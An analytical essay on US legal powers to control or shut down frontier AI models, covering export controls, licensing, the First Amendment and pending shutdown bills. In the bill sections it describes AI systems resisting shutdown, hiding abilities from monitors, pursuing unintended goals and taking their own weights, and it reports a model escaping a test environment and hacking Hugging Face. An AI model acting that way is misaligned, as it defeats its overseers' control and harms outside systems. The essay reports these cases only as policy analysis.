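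Section 744.22 also fits a worldwide bar badly because BIS reviews licence applications under it with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for a sale that might equip the GRU, but under the June order it would also have applied to licences for a British hospital or an Anthropic engineer from India.

### What does section 4817 allow without a published rule?

The June letter's other ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA on emerging technologies. That provision expressly allows Commerce to impose "interim controls" by informing a person that a licence is required. Commerce therefore does not have to publish a rule first, and on that point the letter followed the statute.

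However, the power applies only to technology that the government has identified under subsection (a) of the same section. FindLaw carries the full text. The President must lead an interagency process, in coordination with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, to decide which emerging technologies are essential to national security. The process has to take account of three things:

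- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- what controls would do to its development in the United States;
- whether controls would actually keep it from spreading abroad.

It must also include a period for public notice and comment. Under the statute, an "interim" control is thus one that Commerce can impose only after identifying a technology and before publishing a full regulation.

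There is no sign that the government identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in this way. Kessler said that the order had not gone through an interagency review. Commerce could reply that the United States had already flagged AI as an emerging technology, as Cremean notes, but the three factors are hard to apply to an entire field. For instance, whether other countries already have the technology depends on which model or ability officials mean. Anthropic says that publicly available models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities, and the process is meant to consider facts of this kind.

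In an 18 June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of Congress asked whether Commerce would go through notice and comment if it intended to apply the control generally.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a control under number 0Y521, a holding category. This would give every developer the same threshold and bring the rule closer to a capability control, because the features would determine which models needed a licence. The control would not settle whether remote use is an export.

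### What can a court review?

Section 4821 exempts Commerce's export decisions from most of the APA, so a company cannot use the APA to challenge Commerce for abandoning three advisory opinions without explanation, even though that would be a strong claim against most agencies.

The same section, in the official text published by GovInfo, requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and to explain why. A letter to one company does not amend the regulations, so this requirement does not seem to apply to it either.

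One of the exceptions to the exemption covers civil penalties, which Commerce can impose only after a hearing on the record. In theory, Anthropic could have got that hearing by ignoring the letter and waiting for the government to penalise it. A sensible company would not test the law that way, especially when the government had also threatened criminal penalties in the letter.

That leaves constitutional claims and the claim that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. An ultra vires claim requires more than a debatable reading of a statute, and judges are wary of second-guessing national security decisions. Cremean argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions.

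A challenger to the June order would probably do better to focus on the identification requirement in section 4817, which comes from Congress and is fairly plain, than on whether a prompt "releases" technology. The release question depends on the wording of regulations that Commerce itself wrote, and a judge might let the department stretch them. Even if the section 4817 argument succeeded, Commerce could still rely on section 744.22, so a challenger has to defeat both grounds. Legion, the legal technology start-up with developers in Canada, argues that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so a court may never decide the question.

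### What would the Remote Access Security Act change?

Congress has been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that directly addresses remote use. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting through the cloud the advanced chips they are barred from buying. IAPS cites reports that China could be using the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips this way, which would raise its supply of advanced computing power by about 60%. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026).

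The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition covers much more than chips, but the item must be subject to US export jurisdiction, and the Commerce Secretary must determine that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce could then require licences for such access and punish violations. It would have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

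Under that definition, it would not matter whether a prompt releases technology. A foreign user in Toronto would be accessing Fable 5 remotely, as would one in Boston if the server were in Virginia. IAPS concludes that the House text appears to cover software services and could therefore give BIS clear authority over access to AI models.

The bill would leave some of the problems with the June order in place. Commerce would still have to show that the model is an item subject to its jurisdiction. The bill adds remote access to ten sections of ECRA, but not to section 4817, which contains the emerging-technology power and would still mention only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill also keeps the APA exemption, so companies would gain no new way to challenge how Commerce uses its broad new power over services.

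The Senate version, S. 3519, is much narrower. It covers only rented computing infrastructure, only items on the control list, and only users connected with China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would not have provided a legal basis for the June order. IAPS wants the Senate to add managed platforms on which customers train models. IAPS also argues that if Congress decides to cover software services, it should specify what BIS may and may not control.

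Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that present law does not cover remote access, since the House would be unlikely to vote to create a power that Commerce already had. This inference is sensible but limited, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and courts give little weight to bills that have not become law. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they contain the administering agency's own interpretation of the rules. The bill does show that many people in Washington read those opinions the same way. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, describes remote access as a loophole in export law.

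Latham & Watkins reports that the House bill is before the Senate Banking Committee, and both versions were still pending in late June 2026. If neither becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

### Would sanctions law work better?

Sanctions law covers services more readily than export control law does. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who has declared a national emergency can regulate a wide range of transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of the resulting programmes, and its Russia sanctions cover some cloud-based services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, BIS noted in its 2009 opinion that OFAC might restrict cloud services to blocked persons or embargoed countries even if BIS did not.

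An order against serving a named Russian company would therefore have a sounder basis in IEEPA than in the EAR. A ban on serving all foreigners would be harder to base on IEEPA, because sanctions depend on a declared emergency and usually target particular countries or people. The Harvard Law Review finds that one existing emergency order, Executive Order 13873 on communications technology, is a poor fit for such a ban because it concerns imports and foreign adversaries. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

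The Berman Amendment, an exception in IEEPA, stops the president from using the statute to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion argues that Fable 5 and its answers qualify.

Section 4817 forbids Commerce to use its emerging-technology power on any technology described in IEEPA's list of exceptions, which includes informational materials. The EAR therefore do not entirely lack this limit, as the Harvard Law Review suggests they do. Lutnick relied on section 4817, which brought the exception into the dispute. The exception would not limit section 744.22 in the same way.

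Legion's argument that a model's answers are informational materials also has a weakness. OFAC's version of the exception protects material that already exists, but a model writes each answer when someone asks for it. The fact that the answers do not exist in advance does help Anthropic against Commerce's claim that they are exports, because potential access is not a release.

### How does China's draft treat hosted models?

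It is unclear whether US export controls cover the use of a hosted model, but China has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks on such limits, which the Ministry of Commerce led from June 2026 with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

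The ministry published a draft on 16 October that covers 23 AI technologies. The draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, much as the EAR exclude published material. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

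Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers in Frankfurt, but not to let a German customer use the model on servers in Shanghai. The June letter required Anthropic to have a licence for both kinds of activity.

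## Can the US government require a licence before a model is released?

A release licence would require a developer to get the government's permission before anyone, including Americans, could use a new model, whereas an export licence governs what foreigners may receive. No federal statute clearly gives an agency the power to require a release licence. Congress could probably create that power, provided the statute included the protections that courts demand when officials license speech. The Trump administration has set up a voluntary review of new models that critics regard as in effect a licensing requirement.

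### How a licensing scheme works

A licensing law has to specify who must apply, what test a model must pass, who decides, and where a refused developer can appeal. In a 2025 paper on licensing AI, Mark and Scher consider three points at which a developer might need approval: before training a model, publishing its weights, or opening an API to customers.

They use three US regulators as templates. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then separately certifies a manufacturer to build it. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory research through clinical trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it.

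Under all three, the applicant has to show that its product is safe, and the product stays off the market while officials decide. A later ban puts the burden on the government, since people can use the product until officials act. This difference matters most for open-weight models, because a ban after release comes too late. A ban on a hosted model still works, but it may take away a service that customers have come to depend on, which refusing a licence would not do.

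A duty to publish a safety plan is much lighter than a licence requirement. The developer tells the public how it will test a model and handle the risks, and then decides for itself whether to release it. Officials can punish a developer that breaks the reporting rules.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional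 Research Service, 2026) notes that the order does not define the term. Because the benchmarks are classified, a developer cannot work out on its own whether its model qualifies.

Under the framework, a developer can ask officials whether a model in development is covered, give them access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", and the order sets no timetable for public release, although press accounts often describe the process as a review before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Industry representatives objected that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

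The much-quoted disclaimer in section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This stops officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it is not a promise not to license, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have. When Commerce used export law against Anthropic ten days later, it acted against the spirit of the disclaimer but not its wording. The order also gives nobody a right to sue, so a developer that thinks officials have treated it unfairly cannot rely on the order in court.

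The Congressional Research Service is concerned that a voluntary review would have gaps if a major developer declined to take part.

### Has the review become a licence in practice?

*De facto licensing* exists when companies need the government's approval in practice even though no law requires a licence. Within a week of the June shutdown, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the export controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that might extend to other developers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that such a system exists. Commerce had shown that it could take a model offline within hours by letter, and any developer that later received a "voluntary" request knew this.

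OpenAI received such a request over GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, said it was doing this at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had told OpenAI it could launch the model broadly.

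A week later the practice seemed to be spreading. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that officials now decided which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own early users. One of the sources said future rollouts would need explicit government approval for each partner.

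The White House rejects this description. An official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases, that companies take part voluntarily, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic's models went offline. This supports the official's account, because fear of the same treatment cannot be the whole reason OpenAI cooperated.

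OpenAI dropped a planned launch because officials asked, and widened access after they agreed, as a licence applicant would. The official was right about the law, since no published rule penalises a developer for releasing a model without approval, but the description fits the GPT-5.6 launch poorly. It is harder to tell whether the government has built a lasting system, because the evidence is limited to one launch, one export order and two unnamed sources.

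Much of this would be clear from the framework, but the White House has kept it secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details. In September, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the government gave the non-profit group Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had seen it, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office has since refused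 to hand over key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy. There is no sign that the administration has published the framework since.

### Is an AI model speech?

If a model is speech, requiring a licence to release it is a prior restraint, and courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other regulation. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher answer that question separately for three parts of an AI system.

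Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the *algorithms* used to train and run a model, because people write them in readable programming languages, teach them in universities and argue about them. It probably doesn't protect *weights*, because these are instructions to a machine and nobody uses trillions of numbers to tell another person anything. It probably protects *outputs* as the user's speech. Someone who has a model draft a pamphlet is still expressing a view, even if the wording surprises them, and readers have their own right to receive it. Mark and Scher do not expect courts to give the model its own speech rights.

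Their reasoning draws on lawsuits from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it, so the rule also restricted publication within the US. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. A federal court in California ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999. The panel found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little opportunity to challenge decisions in court. By then the rules were part of the EAR, the same regulations Commerce used against Anthropic.

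Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

These cases support the argument about algorithms well but are weaker authority on weights. The *Bernstein* panel ruled on source code and left object code undecided, although Mark and Scher, who liken weights to object code, read the opinion as denying object code protection. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its encryption rules, so the opinion binds nobody. Comparing weights to object code is still sensible. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study would have a better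 claim than Mark and Scher allow, because the publication would be part of a scientific exchange, as it was for Bernstein.

Even if model weights are not protected speech, a licence requirement could still violate the First Amendment, because refusing a licence for a hosted model would keep people from receiving its answers, which are probably protected.

### Could a licence survive as a prior restraint?

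Courts treat an outright ban on publication as a classic prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. One justice's test was whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Few predictions about an untested AI model could meet that standard.

A licensing scheme is an *administrative* prior restraint, and it can survive if it has the right procedures. The leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned a cinema exhibitor who showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme because a refused exhibitor had to start a court case himself, and could wait a long time for the result. From *Freedman* and later decisions, Mark and Scher derive four safeguards:

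- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The safeguards matter less if the rule is *content-neutral*, meaning it does not depend on what the speech is about. The Supreme Court has upheld permits for large gatherings in parks without the full *Freedman* procedure, though it still required adequate standards and effective court review. A content-neutral rule also needs to meet only "intermediate scrutiny", which requires it to be substantially related to an important government interest. A content-based rule must meet "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

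Mark and Scher expect a licensing law to contain both kinds of rule. They say a test for dangerous behaviour, such as scheming against a model's operators, is aimed at conduct. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a bioweapon is harder to describe that way, because the examiner has to read the model's answer.

Mark and Scher are optimistic that a licence requirement would survive even strict scrutiny, relying on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to train two designated terrorist organisations in resolving conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher also find that courts since *Bernstein* have usually upheld limits on software that does something dangerous. One court let the government prosecute an engineer for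 exporting nuclear simulation software, and others have upheld restrictions on files for 3D-printed guns.

Given those precedents, a court would probably accept the government's interest in stopping cyberattacks or bioweapons. The government would find it harder to show that a licensing law was properly tailored to that interest. The law in *Holder* covered help to named groups, and the gun cases concerned files with essentially one use. Refusing a licence for a general-purpose model would suppress lawful writing, such as pamphlets, along with malware. A developer would argue that a better filter could provide the same protection, and for a hosted model officials might struggle to rebut this. They could answer more easily for open weights, since anyone who downloads them can remove the filter. A law that let the regulator approve a model on condition that it had a particular safeguard would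 be easier to defend than one that only let it approve or refuse.

The current review would fail most of these tests if it were compulsory. Its standards are secret, nobody outside government can tell how long approval takes, and developers cannot appeal. The administration therefore has to argue that the review is voluntary and restrains nobody. Courts, however, consider whether a nominally voluntary scheme is coercive in practice. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated a Rhode Island commission's "advisory" notices to book distributors as censorship, because the distributors understood that prosecution might follow. A developer that received a similar request backed by a threat of export controls could make the same argument, but it would need evidence of the threat, and a company that has publicly agreed to cooperate is unlikely to sue.

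### Why would Congress have to pass a new law?

Even a fair licensing scheme needs authorization by statute. Executive Order 14409 relies only on a general reference to "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". Just Security argues that courts would promptly block any permit system based on the order if it lacked plausible statutory backing.

The administration could look for an older statute that might authorise licensing, but the *major questions doctrine* makes that difficult. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not extend to pushing the country from coal towards other sources of energy. Two years later, in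 *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear statutes.

Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI models is a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They find no agency with the necessary power. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes standards but cannot enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 AI order, lets a president secure supplies for national defence. On a generous reading, it might allow an order requiring cloud companies to serve government-approved customers first, but it would not naturally extend to keeping a developer's model off the market.

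Export control law comes closest to allowing this, because Congress gave the Commerce Department a licensing power there. But that power covers exports and foreign persons, so it offers no clear basis for requiring a licence to offer a model to Americans. It might cover the publication of open weights, which people abroad can download, much as the encryption rules once applied to the encryption program Snuffle. Commerce would first have to deal with the exclusion for published material.

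The government's best reply is that judges read national security statutes more broadly than environmental ones. That might be enough to uphold a narrow emergency measure against one model. It is weak support for a permanent licensing scheme covering a whole industry, and the Supreme Court has been most sceptical when an agency claims a large new power under an old law.

### Is the Atomic Energy Act a good precedent?

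Congress has previously regulated a dangerous new technology in advance. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons development under a civilian commission and created a category called Restricted Data, covering information on making and using atomic weapons and on producing their fuel. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even a private scientist without government funding, until officials declassify it. In 1954 Congress loosened the system so that industry could build nuclear power stations.

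Mark and Scher use the Act as a model for classifying AI *research*. They do not offer its secrecy rules as a precedent for licensing finished models, which is a separate power. Secrecy rules are harder to defend than licensing because they forbid scientists to publish. The better precedent for a release licence is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing of reactors, which also rests on the 1954 Act. It shows that Congress can prohibit anyone from carrying out an activity without a licence, set the test in a statute, and leave the technical detail to experts. Such a law would satisfy the major questions doctrine.

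The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways, starting with materials. A physicist who knows how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can count and guard, whereas someone with a frontier model's weights needs only computers that anyone can buy. This makes release more dangerous and control after release close to impossible, which strengthens the case for acting early but also makes a licence less likely to work.

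Legislators also had stronger evidence of danger in 1946, when everyone knew what an atomic bomb did. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, conceded that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction. Intrusions by AI models into other companies' systems in 2026 have given legislators better evidence, but of a much smaller harm.

A licence requirement for frontier models would also reach further than the nuclear system. Congress built that system when the government did nearly all nuclear work and the public used none of it. Frontier models are private products with hundreds of millions of users, so each refusal or delay would burden far more people.

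In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It is the only case to test the born-secret rule against the First Amendment. No higher court ruled on it, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed the information. Since officials could not keep that information secret in 1979, they have little chance of containing a file on the internet.

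### What would a licence cost?

Critics of licensing most often object to the delay. David Sacks had defended the shutdown of Fable 5 in mid-June, but by the end of the month he warned that the country would deviate from a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", in a post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A US licence requirement would not have stopped the Chinese company Moonshot AI from releasing Kimi K3 in July. CNBC reported that the model had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

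The harm from a licence requirement depends partly on how long each review takes. OpenAI waited twelve days between its limited launch and approval, which is probably too short a delay to lose a race. The bigger risk is that the rules will become outdated. Mark and Scher calculate that an important regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review before the agency proposes it, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 more in a final review. If an agency needed seven or eight months to revise each test, it would be checking new models for outdated dangers. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the regulator from much of this procedure, which would make the scheme faster but remove some of the openness that might protect it from abuse.

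A licence can also entrench the companies that already lead. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big firms have read the administration's framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. The framework's design adds to the problem because, as *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by engaging with the government, and it gains a commercial advantage if officials help it reach early customers. Much of this problem comes from secrecy rather than from licensing itself. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed hacking tests classified but publishing a simple threshold, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. A high threshold would also spare small firms, though it would not help a well-funded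 newcomer or a developer that wants to publish its model's weights.

Political favouritism is the most serious of the three drawbacks. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned before the order that an administration able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions, including over what a model may output. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. Neither organisation shows that such favouritism has happened. But it is harder to rule out because officials have asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

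A statute could reduce the danger of misuse by requiring published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and review by a judge who can overrule the agency. These requirements are close to the *Freedman* safeguards, so a licensing scheme designed to survive in court would also be harder to misuse. The agency would still have some leverage, because a company waiting for approval has good reason to please the people who grant it.

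The case for requiring a licence despite these drawbacks is strongest for open-weight models that pass a published threshold of dangerous ability. It is weaker for hosted models, where later remedies still work. The United States has an informal review backed by an implied threat, which has most of the drawbacks of a licence and few of its protections. When Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed safety commitments at the White House in September, Trump called them "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he still opposed federal legislation.

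## What would the bills before Congress let the government shut down?

Two of the four representatives who had questioned the Commerce Department about the June order introduced bills on 23 July. Ted Lieu's bill would let the government order a shutdown after an AI system has gone out of control or done serious harm. Jay Obernolte's would let the government act earlier, if it finds that a model poses a catastrophic risk. Anthropic later circulated a draft that would require officials to persuade a judge before blocking a model. All three texts would explicitly let officials cut off a model's American users as well as its foreign ones, which no federal statute clearly does now.

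### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would apply to few companies. A company would fall under the bill only if it operates a covered AI system, or a product that contains one, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill covers a system if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

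The bill could therefore cover a large software firm that sells a product built on another company's model, but it apparently would not cover a developer that publishes a model's weights and hosts nothing.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop running the system, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. No law now requires developers to keep a working ability to intervene, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

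The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the orders, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, meaning one of four events:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
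- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The thresholds of ten deaths and $100 million apply only to unintended conduct that causes harm. A model that obtained its own weights without permission would qualify even if nobody was hurt. The definition of loss of control is broad enough to include fairly ordinary faults, such as an AI agent ignoring an instruction while managing a hospital's computers.

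The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This exclusion might cover one of the sponsors' own examples. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, cite an incident in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The bill does not define "structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the incident qualifies, and the government could reply that it no longer counted as a test once the model attacked an outsider.

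An order must be proportionate to the incident. When Homeland Security writes its rules, it must consider a range of measures that companies should be able to take, including slowing the system down, disabling one capability, moving a customer's operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model, and shutting the system down fully. It must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but the bill does not repeat that duty for an emergency order.

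A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer the request within five days, it would count as denied. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no standard of evidence. After notice and a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it violated an emergency order, and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

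The bill leaves existing powers alone, so Commerce could still send a developer an export control letter like the one in June.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote his bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They had released a much longer discussion draft in early June, when the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported. The essay *congress moves at tech pace* says they turned the draft's core into a bill in seven weeks, with four co-sponsors from both parties.

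The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its emergency power would apply to any developer of such a model, regardless of the developer's revenue. That power would also cover development and internal use, so the Commerce Department could stop a company from using an unreleased model in its own research. The AI Kill Switch Act is aimed instead at systems that a company offers to others.

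#### The assessors

The largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization" to examine how they manage catastrophic risks. This would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

Commerce would license the assessors. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit an adequate plan for testing developers' safeguards. Commerce would revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

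The bill would license assessors, who would report at least every six months. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but could not block the model. Developers would not need a licence or an assessor's approval to release a model. Large developers would have to register, publish a safety plan and pay for annual compliance audits.

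#### The power to suspend a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

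- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct such as theft or assault, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This condition is weaker than it sounds because the harm itself need not be near. A model that could help someone attack a power grid at some unknown date arguably poses that risk today.

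The process would begin with a provisional order. Before issuing it, Commerce would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary could skip that step if the danger was too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing and give the developer a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, Commerce would have to share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

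Commerce could then issue a 90-day final order with a written finding, and could renew it repeatedly if it made a new finding on current facts each time. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful. Until the order became final, courts could hear only constitutional claims. The June controls lasted eighteen days, so under this timetable they could have ended without any judge considering whether the evidence justified them.

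An order could apply to one use, one group of people or one way of reaching the model, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. For example, Commerce could forbid Anthropic to offer Fable 5 without a working filter on exploit code and leave everything else running. The bill does not require Commerce to begin with the narrowest order, but Commerce would have to lift any part of an order that is not needed to prevent the risk. If a developer asked it to lift part of an order, Commerce would have 14 days to answer.

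Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The order would bind the developer and people knowingly working with the developer, so it would not stop a stranger from running weights the developer had already published.

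The bill would make this process the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go straight to court over an order that ignored the process. But Lutnick's June letter cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, not a catastrophe, and a future official could do the same. The developer would then have to show that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason for the order. David Sacks' public post about a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable would have been useful evidence of this for Anthropic.

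### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, before it wrote the draft, Anthropic called for governments to be able to block or deter the deployment of models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied an essay by Dario Amodei, named biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as risks, along with automated AI research that could amplify all three. Anthropic also proposed fines tied to a developer's global revenue.

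The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October has a narrower trigger. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It must also involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

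To block a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal judge in Washington, D.C., according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would cause the developer, users and the public. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

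Independent evaluators would register with Commerce, check the developers' models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and the draft would never allow Commerce to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. His worry is sensible, because the developer chooses the evaluator and would prefer an easy audit.

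Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the judge must consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The judge would already have found an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, so the omission probably matters most in close cases, but it would be easy to correct.

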